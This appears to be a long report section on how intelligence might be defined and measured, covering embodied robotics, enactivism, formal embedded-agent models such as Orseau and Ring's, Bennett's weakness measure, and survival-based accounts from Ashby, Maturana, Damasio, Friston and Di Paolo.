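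| Walker | Total cost of transport | Mechanical cost | Source of the robot figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | about 0.2 | about 0.05 | – |
| Cornell robot | about 0.2 | about 0.055 | measured |
| Asimo | about 3.2 | about 1.6 | estimated from Honda's published data |

By these figures, Asimo needs sixteen times as much energy as the Cornell robot to move the same weight over the same distance. The estimate for Asimo is rough because it assumes the robot walks at top speed until its battery is empty, but an error of a factor of two would still leave a large gap.

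Asimo can climb stairs and kick a ball, while the Cornell robot specialises in walking. Bhounsule's (2017) review, *Control based on passive dynamic walking*, found robots of this kind efficient but limited in stability, robustness and versatility. The design does not guarantee efficiency, either. An earlier four-legged Delft robot had a total cost of transport of about 1.3, because its compressed-air system used 36 watts to produce about 3 watts of useful work.

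Still, the robots are good evidence that a body's mechanics can reduce the control needed for steady walking on a flat floor. The MIT robot extends this evidence to learning. With its motors at their zero position, it behaves like an unpowered walker. A learning program then makes small random changes to 35 numbers in the controller and keeps those that improve the walk. It usually finds a good controller within ten minutes, or about 600 steps. Earlier attempts with other two-legged robots needed either movements that engineers had programmed in advance or a prohibitive number of trials in simulation.

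How much of this counts as intelligence depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent. If the legs belong to the environment, as in Legg and Hutter's framework, the Cornell robot's designers gave a very simple agent an easy environment. Someone who follows Chollet could treat the legs as built-in knowledge and give the robot no credit for learning. Embodied theorists count the legs and the controller together as the agent, and the measurements are consistent with all three descriptions.

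### Perceiving as something an organism does

In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), the biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch held that perceiving consists in guiding one's actions, and that how an organism acts partly determines what there is for it to perceive. They called this the *enactive* view. They rejected the idea that perception gives the mind a picture of a ready-made world, which the mind then uses to decide what to do. The enactive view draws partly on autopoiesis, a theory of living things explained in a later section.

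Colour was one of their main examples. Surfaces reflect light whether or not anyone is looking, but which surfaces match in colour depends on the receptors and nervous system of the animal looking at them. They also cited an experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who raised kittens in the dark and let them see only under controlled conditions. Some kittens walked while pulling others in a basket, so both groups saw much the same things. When Held and Hein released them, the kittens that had walked behaved normally, but the others bumped into objects and fell off edges.

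This is good evidence that kittens need to move to learn to use sight for movement. It is much weaker evidence about abstract thought, and it can't show whether intelligence requires a body, because the kittens in the baskets had bodies too.

The enactive view is a problem for any measure in which an environment sends symbols to an agent over a channel. Legg and Hutter take the sets of possible observations and actions as given. If the enactive view is right, an organism's body and history determine what counts as an observation for it, so whoever fixes the symbols in advance has already done some of the organism's perceiving. For example, a person and a bat in the same dark room would receive different symbols.

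Legg and Hutter's framework can accommodate part of this. An agent's actions can change what it observes next, so it can move its head to judge how far away something is, and its score rises if this helps. But the framework leaves out how the channel came to exist. Two agents must also share a channel for their scores to be comparable, and the comparison then favours the agent that the channel suits better.

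### From insects to abstract thought

Walking and avoiding walls are very different from proving theorems. A critic can accept everything claimed about the robots and still say that the approach stops at the level of insects, because people can think about numbers, past events and things that don't exist, none of which a sensor can detect.

Brooks replied that vertebrates appeared about 550 million years ago, but people have been writing for only about 5,000 years. He inferred that moving and perceiving in a changing world are hard to develop, and that reasoning and language are fairly easy once those abilities exist. Dreyfus agrees that everyday coping is the basis of higher intelligence. The argument from time is weak, however, because evolution was not aiming to produce reasoning, so the time it took doesn't show how difficult reasoning is. Engineers have sometimes made progress in the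 reverse order. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, when robots still walked badly.

Dreyfus replies differently, using his account of skill. Chess is about as abstract as any game, yet grandmasters rely on the same trained recognition of situations as expert drivers. Abstract thought may therefore be another form of skilled coping. This supports his claim that expertise isn't rule-following more than it supports the claim that intelligence needs a body, because chess can be played entirely by post. Others point to childhood. In 2005 the psychologist Linda Smith proposed that human thinking develops through continual physical interaction with the world. This report discusses the evidence for her claim later.

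Dreyfus himself criticized Brooks on this point. He argued that Brooks's robots respond only to a few fixed features, so they never face the problem of deciding what is relevant when circumstances change. In the 1990s Brooks and the philosopher Daniel Dennett moved on to Cog, a humanoid robot that was supposed to speak, handle objects and protect itself. Dreyfus reports that Cog achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Dennett told him that the team had been making progress on every goal, though more slowly than expected, and blamed a lack of graduate students.

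Dreyfus thought it was a mistake to assume that adding complexity to insect intelligence leads towards human intelligence. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had called this kind of reasoning the first-step fallacy, and Dreyfus's brother compared it to treating a monkey's first climb up a tree as progress towards the moon. Brooks was willing to consider that artificial systems lacked some principle found in living ones. Dreyfus thought they lacked a world organised by their own needs, interests and bodily capacities.

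One failed robot doesn't show that the approach can't scale, but the successes of simple robots don't show that it can.

### What embodied theorists would measure

Theorists of embodied intelligence can measure a robot's energy use, its recovery from a push, the range of ground it can cross, and how quickly it learns to do so. Pfeifer and Scheier also proposed looking for a combination of diversity and compliance. An intelligent agent complies with the constraints of its surroundings, such as gravity and friction, and uses them to produce varied behaviour. A ball rolling downhill complies with these constraints but has only one behaviour, while a robot that moves its joints at random has great variety but soon falls over because it doesn't comply with them.

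Few embodied theorists have turned physical quantities such as cost of transport into a single score for intelligence. One quantity alone would not be enough. Collins and colleagues give a freight train a mechanical cost of transport of about 0.003, far below a person's 0.05, but nobody thinks the train is more intelligent. A score that combined several quantities would need weights, for example to compare the Cornell robot's efficiency with Asimo's ability to climb stairs, and embodied theorists have no equivalent of Legg and Hutter's rule for setting the weights.

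A score would also describe a body together with its surroundings. The Cornell robot's performance drops sharply when it faces a staircase, although the robot itself has not changed. Legg and Hutter deal with this by summing performance over all computable environments, but most of those have no floor or gravity, so legs would be useless in them.

Dreyfus also argues that in reinforcement learning the researcher defines success, whereas for an agent in the world success depends on the agent's own satisfaction. We can still measure skill at tennis because tennis has a scoring system, but no such system ranks a good tennis player against someone who can find their way around a strange city. Michael Timothy Bennett's formal version of enactivism, which the next section explains, is one attempt to give the embodied account its own measure.

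## Formal measures for agents that are part of their environment

Embodied theorists object that Legg and Hutter separate the agent from the world it acts in, but one can raise the same problem without mentioning bodies. Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The forum post *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources* points out that a gift of a billion dollars would greatly increase this ability, though it wouldn't make anyone more intelligent in the ordinary sense. The same is true of physical strength, good looks and powerful friends.

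A commenter replied that money is part of the state of the world, whereas the measure rates learning algorithms, which bring only their way of reasoning to each environment. The commenter is right about the formula, because Υ scores a policy, and a bank balance is part of some environments, not of the policy. A rich person and a poor person therefore get the same score if they would respond identically to every possible history.

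The reply works only if we can distinguish the agent from its environment. The post's author answered that, unless one believes in an immaterial mind, intelligence depends on a person's body just as charisma and strength do. The commenter conceded that the boundary becomes fuzzier when the agent is part of its environment.

Spending money can also change an agent's policy. If the owner of a chess program spends some of the billion on a faster computer, the program can search further before its clock runs out, so it chooses different moves. Its score can change too, although the owner bought only hardware.

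The post's author suggested a different distinction: intelligence helps an agent choose its plans as well as carry them out, while wealth mainly helps it carry them out. This is closer to ordinary usage, but the boundary still isn't sharp, because possessions can also help an agent choose a plan, as a map and a notebook do for someone planning a journey.

### An agent that the environment computes

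In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can rewrite the player's mind. In Legg and Hutter's framework, too, the environment exchanges symbols with the agent but can't read its program, slow it down, alter it or destroy it, a protection that real brains and computers lack.

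Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove this protection in stages. They start with an idea from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who gave an agent's program limited memory and a fixed amount of computing time per turn. If the program hasn't finished in time, the agent takes a default action. Orseau and Ring note that without such limits, a machine built to maximise Legg and Hutter's measure would compute forever and never act.

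The next formulation makes the agent's code and memory part of the environment. At each turn the agent proposes its next program, which the environment may keep, corrupt or replace. Such an agent can predict that engineers will update its code, which AIXI can't do even in principle.

No agent can now do at least as well as every other agent in every environment, because for each agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. The environment has access to the agent's code, so it can treat two programs differently even if they would always act the same way. Legg and Hutter's principle that the same policy earns the same score therefore no longer holds.

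Up to this point, a separate and possibly infinite machine still runs the agent's code. In the last stage the environment itself does the computing. The agent is then a pattern of bits that changes by the same rules as everything around it. Actions and observations disappear from the formula, and so does the time limit, because the environment determines how much computing the agent can do. The value of a history is:

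V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ × u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)], summed over every possible πₜ

Here π₁ is the agent's initial program, and πₜ is what the environment has turned it into by step t. The function ρ gives the probability of each possible next state. The utility function u assigns the history so far a number between 0 and 1, and γₜ is the weight of step t, with the weights adding up to 1. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value among those of at most l bits, where l is the length of the longest program that the programmers are prepared to write. The only choice is the one the programmers make when they write π₁, and the environment determines what happens after that.

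Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that all change by one fixed rule. The agent starts as a square of cells, and one pattern inside the square is its "heart". Utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart. Suppose a bare heart has a 10 per cent chance of being hit at each step, while a heart that can detect gliders and move aside has a 2 per cent chance. The first lasts 10 steps on average and the second 50, so the second is the better agent, provided the detector fits into l bits.

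However, the formula does not distinguish between ways of surviving. The Game of Life also has eaters, small static patterns that absorb a glider arriving on the right path and then return to their original shape. A heart surrounded by eaters might outlast one that dodges gliders, and so get a higher value without detecting or learning anything. The billion-dollar objection therefore applies again, and there is no longer a boundary between agent and environment that could be used to answer it. Orseau and Ring expect that an agent with enough bits may need to learn and react intelligently, but they also say that humans survive partly because of their skulls.

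Orseau and Ring acknowledge other drawbacks. The heart may drift out of its original square, and u may depend on the whole grid, for example on the number of live cells. This makes it unclear whether the agent is π₁, or the part of the grid that u evaluates, or something else. What an agent does is also harder to reason about without actions and observations. Someone also has to supply u and ρ, and Orseau and Ring admit that they greatly lack insight into ρ, which stands for the universe we live in. Using a universal mixture for ρ would bring back the arbitrary reference machine.

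Wyeth and Hutter think this model seems to capture all the problems of being part of an environment, but they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. The eaters are a good reason to share their doubt. The model describes what AI developers face more realistically than Legg and Hutter's does, but it is a less selective measure of intelligence because armour can also raise an agent's score.

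### Software and its interpreter

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that the idea of intelligent software is flawed because software does nothing until hardware interprets it. Descartes thought that an immaterial mind moved the body through the pineal gland. Bennett sees the same mistake in the idea of a software mind controlling a hardware body, and calls it computational dualism.

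In the Two Coins Game with biased coins, for example, a program might always output the symbol 2. On one machine this is a guess of two heads, which earns 64 cents a round. On another, whose wiring swaps 0 and 2, it is a guess of no heads and earns 4 cents. The program's earnings therefore depend on both the program and the machine that runs it.

This doesn't yet count against Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, which scores policies. The two machines follow different policies, so they can get different scores. Bennett's objection applies to Υ because Υ depends on the choice of reference machine. He treats Leike and Hutter's results about that dependence as one instance of a general fault in how people think about AI.

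His alternative formalizes the enactive view, with no separate agent. The environment is a set of states, and a fact is the set of states in which it is true. A *vocabulary* is the set of facts available in some part of the environment, such as a computer or an organism. A statement is any collection of facts from the vocabulary that can be true together. Its completions are all the statements that contain it, including the statement itself.

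A rule for behaviour is also a statement, and its *weakness* is the number of its completions. A weak rule constrains behaviour loosely. Bennett contrasts weakness with simplicity, which he measures by how few facts the rule contains, much as Legg and Hutter measure it by the length of a program.

Suppose there are only four animals, and the vocabulary has eight facts:

- The penguin is a penguin, is warm-blooded and lays eggs.
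- The robin is warm-blooded, lays eggs, flies, sings and nests in trees.
- The snake lays eggs and slithers.
- The dog is warm-blooded and barks.

A learner gets full descriptions of the penguin, the snake and the dog, and has to find a rule that accepts the penguin as a bird and rejects the other two. "Is a penguin" works, and so does "is warm-blooded and lays eggs". The second rule needs both conditions because the dog is also warm-blooded and the snake also lays eggs.

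| Rule | Facts in the rule | Completions, all eight facts | Completions without "flies", "sings" and "nests in trees" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a penguin | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Is warm-blooded and lays eggs | 2 | 9 | 2 |

With all eight facts, the second rule has nine completions. Eight add none, some or all of the robin's other three facts, and the ninth adds "is a penguin". A learner who prefers the simplest rule chooses "is a penguin" and wrongly rejects the robin, while one who prefers the weakest rule accepts the robin.

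Bennett relies on earlier proofs that the weakest correct rule is most likely to generalise if all tasks are equally probable. Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, also reports experiments in which choosing weak rules instead of simple ones improved the rate of generalisation by 110 to 500 per cent. These relative figures do not show how often either method succeeded, since a rise from 1 to 6 per cent and a rise from 15 to 90 per cent are both improvements of 500 per cent. The comparison also depends on a particular vocabulary, so it is evidence that weakness can do better than simplicity, but not that it does so in every vocabulary.

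Simple rules often do generalise well, and Bennett offers an explanation. If a goal-directed process such as natural selection shapes a finite vocabulary, it is efficient for versatile rules to have short forms. English, for example, has the short word "bird". If we added "is a bird" to the vocabulary above, that single fact would cover both the penguin and the robin. Simplicity would then correlate with good generalisation without causing it.

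### Whether weakness escapes the choice of language

The last column of the table is for a learner who can't register flying, singing or nesting. The animals are the same and both rules still fit the examples, but "is a penguin" is now the weaker rule, because it has four completions and the other rule has two. A learner who prefers weak rules now rejects the robin. Changing the vocabulary has reversed the ranking of the rules, just as changing the reference machine reversed the ranking of the specialist and the generalist.

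Bennett compares vocabularies by the *utility* of a task in each one, which he defines as the weakness of the task's weakest correct rule minus the number of correct outputs. The example has one correct output, the full description of the penguin, so its utility is 9 − 1 = 8 with all eight facts and 4 − 1 = 3 with five. The richer vocabulary is better by this measure. Utility is highest when the vocabulary contains every possible fact, and Bennett takes this to mean that no interpreter stands between the rule and the world.

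In that vocabulary every group of animals corresponds to a fact, so a single fact can express any rule. Bennett concludes that differences in complexity are an illusion that limited vocabularies create. The weakest correct rule in the complete vocabulary, however, is "anything except the snake and the dog". It accepts the robin, but it would also accept a goldfish if the world contained one. A complete vocabulary includes every way of grouping the unseen animals, without favouring the groupings we find sensible. The good result in the table came from the limited vocabulary, which happened to include the right facts.

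I think Bennett's formalism therefore still depends on a choice of language, which is now made by choosing the vocabulary. He assumes that all tasks are equally likely, on the grounds that any other assumption would make the environment favor some goals over others. But the vocabulary determines which tasks exist, so this assumption also depends on the vocabulary.

A defender could say that an organism's body determines its vocabulary. As in Dreyfus's account, this would settle which vocabulary to use for one kind of organism, but not for comparisons between different kinds.

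Bennett also infers that artificial general intelligence will be safer and more limited than others have theorised, because no finite system can have the complete vocabulary that his upper bound requires. This inference is weak, because knowing that a finite system can't reach the bound isn't enough to determine how close it can come or how capable it would be.

### Universal agents that predict themselves

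Other researchers keep AIXI's mathematics but have the agent predict its own actions too. Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct version, which they call joint AIXI. It uses Solomonoff's universal distribution to predict its actions and perceptions as one sequence.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that this kind of prediction can fail in an extremely simple environment that repeats each action back to the agent as its perception. A person would notice the pattern almost at once, but for some sequences of actions the predictor never becomes reliably confident of it. These sequences are uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter chose them to make the predictor fail, so joint AIXI might never produce one. The result therefore shows a weakness in the method but doesn't prove that the agent would behave badly. They also show that rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 lets the predictor learn any deterministic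 computable environment.

Joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of the worlds it considers, so its own behaviour isn't among its hypotheses. Researchers have solved this problem with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what a machine will probably do, even if the machine consults the same oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. Wyeth and Hutter consider AIXI with such an oracle an excellent approach. Unlike standard AIXI, this version has a known procedure that gives better approximations the longer it runs. They say its serious limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power.

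*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends this work to agents that consider themselves part of the world. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe that generates the agent's actions as well as its perceptions. The agent is therefore uncertain about its own policy, and every action it takes is evidence about which universe it is in.

This matters most when the universe contains similar agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets a reward of 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a higher reward whatever the other player does, so an agent that ignores what its choice reveals about the other player will defect. Two copies of such an agent get 0.2 each.

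An embedded agent reasons that a similar agent will probably make the same choice. If q is the probability that the choices match, cooperating is worth 0.6q and defecting is worth 0.2q + (1 − q). Cooperating is better once q exceeds about 71 per cent, so two agents that know they are copies cooperate and get 0.6 each. Some decision theorists reject this reasoning because one agent's choice doesn't *cause* the other's. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defends it on the grounds that an agent's decision is one of the events in the universe it has to predict, not an intervention from outside.

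The universal prior favours universes with similar agents. If an agent's program is 1,000 bits long and the world contains a copy of it, the program for the whole universe has to include those bits only once. That program is roughly 1,000 bits shorter than separate descriptions of the agent and its surroundings combined, so the prior gives that universe far more weight. The main theorem is that a link of this kind exists on every reference machine.

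The framework resolves the part of the objection about self-knowledge, because its agents can represent themselves as part of the world and take account of others who are predicting them. It doesn't solve the problem of dogmatic priors and may make it worse, because an embedded agent can believe that merely departing from its usual policy is strong evidence that it lives in a universe with little reward.

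The agents are also incomputable, so no environment can limit their thinking time. They must all use the same oracle, which in effect settles their predictions of one another in advance. The sets of possible actions and perceptions are given from the start, so the enactive question of where they come from remains open. An appendix explicitly excludes the case where the agent or its environment modifies the agent's policy, which is the case Orseau and Ring started with.

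## Intelligence as the ability to stay alive

Orseau and Ring used survival in the Game of Life only as an example of a goal, but in the survival-based account, survival is the purpose of intelligence. In *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, Bruiger (2021) writes, "Biologically, intelligence is the ability to survive."

### Bruiger's argument

Bruiger traces the concept of intelligence to people comparing one another's abilities. They then extended the comparison to other animals, and later to machines. The original cases were all organisms shaped by natural selection. He argues that if we drop both the human and the biological standard, only the laws of physics limit what could count as intelligence.

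Bruiger then asks why anything matters to an organism. An animal that finds no food dies, so food matters to it whether or not anyone is watching. He credits this idea to the philosopher Hans Jonas. Machines don't depend on their surroundings in this way, even if they have physical parts. By this standard the Cornell walking robot isn't truly embodied, because falling over doesn't matter to it. Bruiger complains that research on how a robot's shape can replace computation misses this.

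The same point applies to reward. A trainer can teach a dog with food because the dog already needs food. A program that plays the Two Coins Game receives a number, which matters only to the people who wrote the program or use it. Bruiger concludes that both the goals and the intelligence belong to those people. Chollet also credits the programmer when a program contains a ready-made solution, but he would credit the machine if it learned. Bruiger would do so only if the machine also worked to keep itself in existence.

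He infers that a measure of intelligence that leaves out biology has no fixed basis. Each organism's intelligence suits its own way of life, while a universal intelligence would need a universal environment with no particular features.

The first step is the weakest, because the origin of a concept doesn't determine what it applies to. People got the idea of flight from birds, yet aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Bruiger answers that birds and aeroplanes share more than aerodynamics, since both involve a creature's wish to get from one place to another. But an aeroplane flies even though only the people on board have that wish. Similarly, a machine could solve problems even if people supplied all its goals. Bruiger's claim that an organism's goals aren't arbitrary is stronger, and the older theories he draws on explain it in more detail.

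### Ashby's essential variables and the homeostat

*The Thinking Machine* (Haug, 2016) describes the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby as a central figure in post-war British cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952) treats the brain as a specialised means of survival, like any other organ.

Ashby defines survival exactly, in terms of an animal's *essential variables*. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one makes no important difference, but if his systolic blood pressure falls from 120 to 30 millimetres of mercury, he soon dies. An experimenter can identify the essential variables by changing each variable and watching what follows. Some changes fade away, while others grow until the animal has become something very different. An animal survives as long as its essential variables stay within their limits, and Ashby calls behaviour *adaptive*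 if it keeps them there.

Blood sugar, for example, should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. When it falls too low, the liver turns its stores into glucose and the animal gets hungry. When it rises too high, insulin makes the liver take glucose back, and the kidneys excrete some of the excess. The physiologist Walter Cannon had named this kind of regulation homeostasis, and Ashby extended the idea to behaviour in general. A cat that sits at the right distance from a fire keeps its skin temperature within limits, and so does a person who closes a window in winter.

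The regulation of blood sugar is inborn, but a kitten has to learn about fires. At first it may walk almost into one. Ashby wanted to know how a mechanism could change its own behaviour for the better, and built a machine, the homeostat, to demonstrate his answer. It works as follows:

1. Each of four units has a pivoted magnet on top, and sends out a current proportional to the magnet's distance from its central position.
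2. The currents flow to the other units and turn their magnets, so every magnet affects every other.
3. A switch in each unit determines how strongly, and in which direction, an incoming current acts. It has 25 positions, with values that Ashby took from a table of random numbers.
4. If the four switches suit one another, the magnets return to the centre after a push. Otherwise each movement makes the next one larger.
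5. When a magnet has turned about 45 degrees, its unit's switch starts stepping through its positions, and it stops when the magnet comes back.

The four switches have 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations, and nothing in the machine identifies in advance which ones work. The machine changes its settings while it is unstable and stops when it reaches a combination that works, a property Ashby called *ultrastability*.

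In a test with one unit, Ashby reversed a connection, which made the unit unstable, and the first new setting restored its stability. When he reversed it again, three settings failed before a fourth worked. He also joined two magnets with a glass fibre, a complication he hadn't thought of when he built the machine. The homeostat reached settings that were stable with the fibre in place, and became unstable again when he removed it. Ashby compared the machine with an ordinary automatic pilot, which would tip the aeroplane further and further over if someone connected it to the wing flaps the wrong way round. An ultrastable pilot would change its own settings until the aeroplane flew level.

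These tests count against part of Bruiger's claim about tools, because Ashby didn't know which settings would cope with the fibre. The homeostat reached them by interacting with its surroundings. But the goal was still Ashby's, because he chose the 45-degree limit and exceeding it does the homeostat no harm, whereas an animal dies if its blood pressure leaves its limits.

Random search also becomes slow as the number of parts grows. Suppose ten parts must all be right at the same time, and each has an even chance of being right. A machine that resets all of them after every failure needs 1,024 attempts on average, while one that keeps the parts that already work needs about five. Ashby recognised the problem and spent much of the book on systems whose parts can adapt partly independently of one another.

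### Autopoiesis and the claim that living is cognition

The Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana described systems that depend on their own regulation. A cell's enzymes make the molecules that the cell consists of, including more enzymes and the membrane that holds everything together, and the cell ceases to exist if this production stops. *Biology of Cognition* (Maturana, 1970) calls this organisation circular because the system produces the parts that produce it. Maturana and Francisco Varela, a co-author of *The Embodied Mind*, later named it *autopoiesis*, or self-production.

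Maturana argues that a cell's circular organisation can continue only if certain conditions recur. For example, a cell that lives on sugar has to encounter sugar again. He describes this as a prediction built into the cell's organisation, and the cell disintegrates if the prediction fails. The prediction concerns a class of events rather than a particular one, since any sugar molecule of the right kind will do.

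He defines cognition as acting in ways relevant to one's own maintenance, and concludes that "living as a process is a process of cognition". This applies even to organisms without a nervous system. In his view, a nervous system extends cognition but doesn't create it. For example, light changes the sensors in a cat's eye, but the cat responds to a bird, which it detects through the relations among many sensors.

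Maturana defines an organism's *niche* as all the kinds of interaction it can enter, and the niche makes up the organism's entire cognitive reality. A human observer sees the organism together with its surroundings, including things that don't exist for the organism. This account extends the enactive objection against Legg and Hutter's fixed set of observations to cover all living things.

Maturana's conclusion follows largely from his definitions. He declines to define "cognition" formally at the start and lets its meaning emerge from how he uses it. In ordinary language, a cell that can't live without sugar needs sugar but doesn't predict it, just as a lamp needs electricity without predicting it. Maturana could answer that a cell, unlike a lamp, produces itself. This difference explains why failure matters to the cell, but it doesn't justify calling the cell's requirement a prediction.

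Maturana also writes about cognition rather than intelligence. Bruiger goes further and says that an autopoietic system's intelligence is ultimately its ability to preserve itself.

### Damasio and machines that could come to harm

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio connects homeostasis with feeling. He thinks feelings such as hunger and pain are how the state of life in the body appears in the mind. Closer to Truth's *Damasio's Homeostatic Feelings and Emergence of Consciousness* quotes his claim that consciousness allows an organism to regulate its life deliberately instead of automatically.

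In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) object that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals doesn't specify whose goals they are. They argue that an agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as a goal that governs its other goals. Today's robots don't need such a goal as long as people keep them charged, connected and at the right temperature.

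They therefore propose robots that can come to harm. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes a possible robot made of soft materials that contain electronic sensors. If a cut through its skin threatened the parts underneath, the sensors would register the damage and the robot would start a repair. A neural network would learn which events outside the robot go with which changes inside it. Man and Damasio hope such a robot would discover its basic goals for itself and find new ways to protect itself. In a later Science News interview, *‘Feeling & Knowing’ explores the origin and evolution of consciousness*, Damasio repeated that robots would need some vulnerability to become conscious.

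This is a proposal, not an experimental result. Man and Damasio also predict that their machines would work better across a range of environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's standard of success. If they are right, self-preservation is a good way to produce intelligence, but that wouldn't show that intelligence *is* self-preservation. Their claim that advanced thought grew out of abilities that first served homeostasis doesn't show this either, because traits can evolve to serve new purposes, as fins did when they evolved into hands.

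The approach still has supporters. *Homeostasis as a foundation for adaptive and emotional artificial intelligence* traces the idea to Ashby's homeostat. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, count Damasio's theory and autopoiesis among several prominent theories that base intelligence on survival. They reject the conclusion that only organisms can be intelligent, arguing that survival is just one difficult goal among others. A later section examines this reply.

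### Friston's free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose work Man and Damasio cite, has tried to express persistence mathematically. His free energy principle starts from the observation that a living thing occupies only a small share of the states it could be in. A fish is nearly always in water, for example. Friston measures how unusual a sensory state s is by its *surprise*:

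surprise = −log₂ p(s)

Here p(s) is the probability of finding that kind of organism in that state. If a fish spends 1,023 out of every 1,024 moments in water, being in water has a surprise of about 0.001 bits and being out of it 10 bits. The fish has to keep its average surprise low to continue to exist as a fish.

An organism can't calculate surprise directly, because it would need to consider every possible cause of what it senses. Friston therefore uses *free energy*, which equals surprise plus a penalty for errors in the organism's internal estimate of those causes. The penalty is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise. An organism can reduce free energy by improving the estimate, which Friston identifies with perception, or by acting to change what it senses.

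The principle describes perception, action and homeostasis in the same terms, but it doesn't rank organisms by intelligence. Anything that stays in its usual states has low average surprise. A limpet that hardly moves could have lower average surprise than a rat exploring a city, but few people would call the limpet more intelligent.

### Why survival alone gives no degrees

Bruiger accepts that every living thing is successful by definition, and therefore intelligent. Under this definition, intelligence has no degrees, and an oak, a bacterium and a physicist all have it because they are alive. In Carnap's terms, the definition does badly on similarity to ordinary use. It also does badly on fruitfulness, because a property that every organism has can't explain any difference between organisms.

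Lifespan and number of descendants, the obvious ways to measure degrees of intelligence on this account, don't help, because some pine trees live far longer than people and bacteria leave far more descendants. Bruiger's own remark that every species is smart enough for its niche suggests that there may be no common ranking at all, a problem that a later section discusses.

Bruiger's account of evolution raises another difficulty. He says that natural selection favours automatic behaviour in stable conditions, and that general intelligence helps mainly in unstable ones and requires a lot of brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy. This is plausible, but it treats general intelligence as one means of survival among others, so a species can survive well with very little of it. Bruiger is therefore using "intelligence" in a second sense, which survival alone doesn't define.

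### Di Paolo's adaptivity

Ezequiel Di Paolo, an enactive theorist, argued in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005) that self-production is all or nothing. A system either maintains its organisation or falls apart, and as long as it holds together, the theory of self-production alone gives no basis for calling one of its states better than another. Some self-producing systems might withstand some damage without responding to it.

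Di Paolo therefore added *adaptivity*. An adaptive system can tell, at least in some circumstances, whether it is moving towards or away from the limits of what it can survive. If it is moving towards them, it acts to change direction before it reaches them.

Suppose two cells each have 40 units of energy, use 5 a minute and die if they fall below 10. The water around them has run out of sugar. The first cell only absorbs sugar that reaches it, so it falls to 10 units after six minutes. The second starts swimming when its energy drops to 25, after three minutes, which leaves it three more minutes to find sugar. After two minutes both cells are alive with 30 units each, but only the second has a mechanism for correcting falling energy. That mechanism gives it a basis for ranking some states as better than others while it is still alive.

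*Enactive Approach* (Di Paolo and Thompson, 2012) describes adaptivity and related ideas as extensions of the original theory of autopoiesis, and perhaps departures from it. For intelligence, adaptivity seems to be a departure, because it separates what an organism does about danger from the mere fact that it is alive.

Barrett thinks that adaptivity clarifies how an organism's self-production is linked to what things mean to it, but leaves the nature of value ambiguous. The original theory only ruled out whatever would destroy the organism, whereas later enactive work attributes purposes to organisms. If avoiding death is the only value, skill at activities such as chess hardly counts as intelligence, but if there are other values, the theory has to explain where they come from.

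Adaptivity does allow comparisons, because one organism may detect danger earlier than another, respond to more kinds of danger, or recover from a worse state. It also suggests that we could exclude the effect of armour, such as the eaters around a Game of Life heart, by counting only the survival that results from an organism's own responses.

For example, suppose a tortoise and a mouse face the same hundred dangers. The table gives invented figures for how many each would survive.

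| Animal | Survives without responding | Survives when it responds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tortoise | 80 | 85 | 5 |
| Mouse | 20 | 70 | 50 |

The tortoise survives more often, but the mouse owes far more of its survival to what it does.

This is still only the outline of a measure, because someone has to choose the hundred dangers, and a list with more droughts and fewer cats might reverse the result. Di Paolo provides no rule for that choice, so the problem of weighting arises again. An experimenter also cannot simply switch off an organism's responses, because many of them, such as breathing faster when carbon dioxide builds up, help keep it alive from moment to moment. Adaptivity therefore allows the survival-based account to recognize degrees of intelligence, but does not yet place them on a single scale. The Survival Game, discussed in the next section, gets a number by counting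 failures instead.

### Reflexes, growth and single cells

Adaptivity still includes many responses that few people would call intelligent. Ashby's own examples of homeostasis include the skin producing more pigment in sunshine and the bone marrow producing more red blood cells after a haemorrhage. Both responses keep an essential variable within limits, so both would count as intelligent if intelligence were simply adaptivity.

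Bruiger accepts that reflexes and instincts are no less intelligent for being inflexible, provided they serve the organism. That is consistent with his definition, but it removes the distinction between inborn and learned behaviour, which the definition ought to explain. Ashby keeps the distinction. He says that coughing depends on an inborn mechanism that natural selection has perfected and that an individual's experience hardly changes, whereas a kitten's behaviour near a fire changes within its lifetime. In the homeostat, the magnets' return to the centre corresponds to the reflex, and the switches' search for new settings corresponds to learning.

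Some researchers who study cells and plants reply that we draw the line in the wrong place because we start from human beings. Bruiger cites Pamela Lyon's *biogenic* approach, which starts from what every organism must do, including assessing its situation and responding to what is good or bad for it. On this approach, a nervous system is only one way of doing these things, and plants manage without one. A Venus flytrap, for example, normally closes only after two touches to its trigger hairs in quick succession, so it must retain some trace of the first touch.

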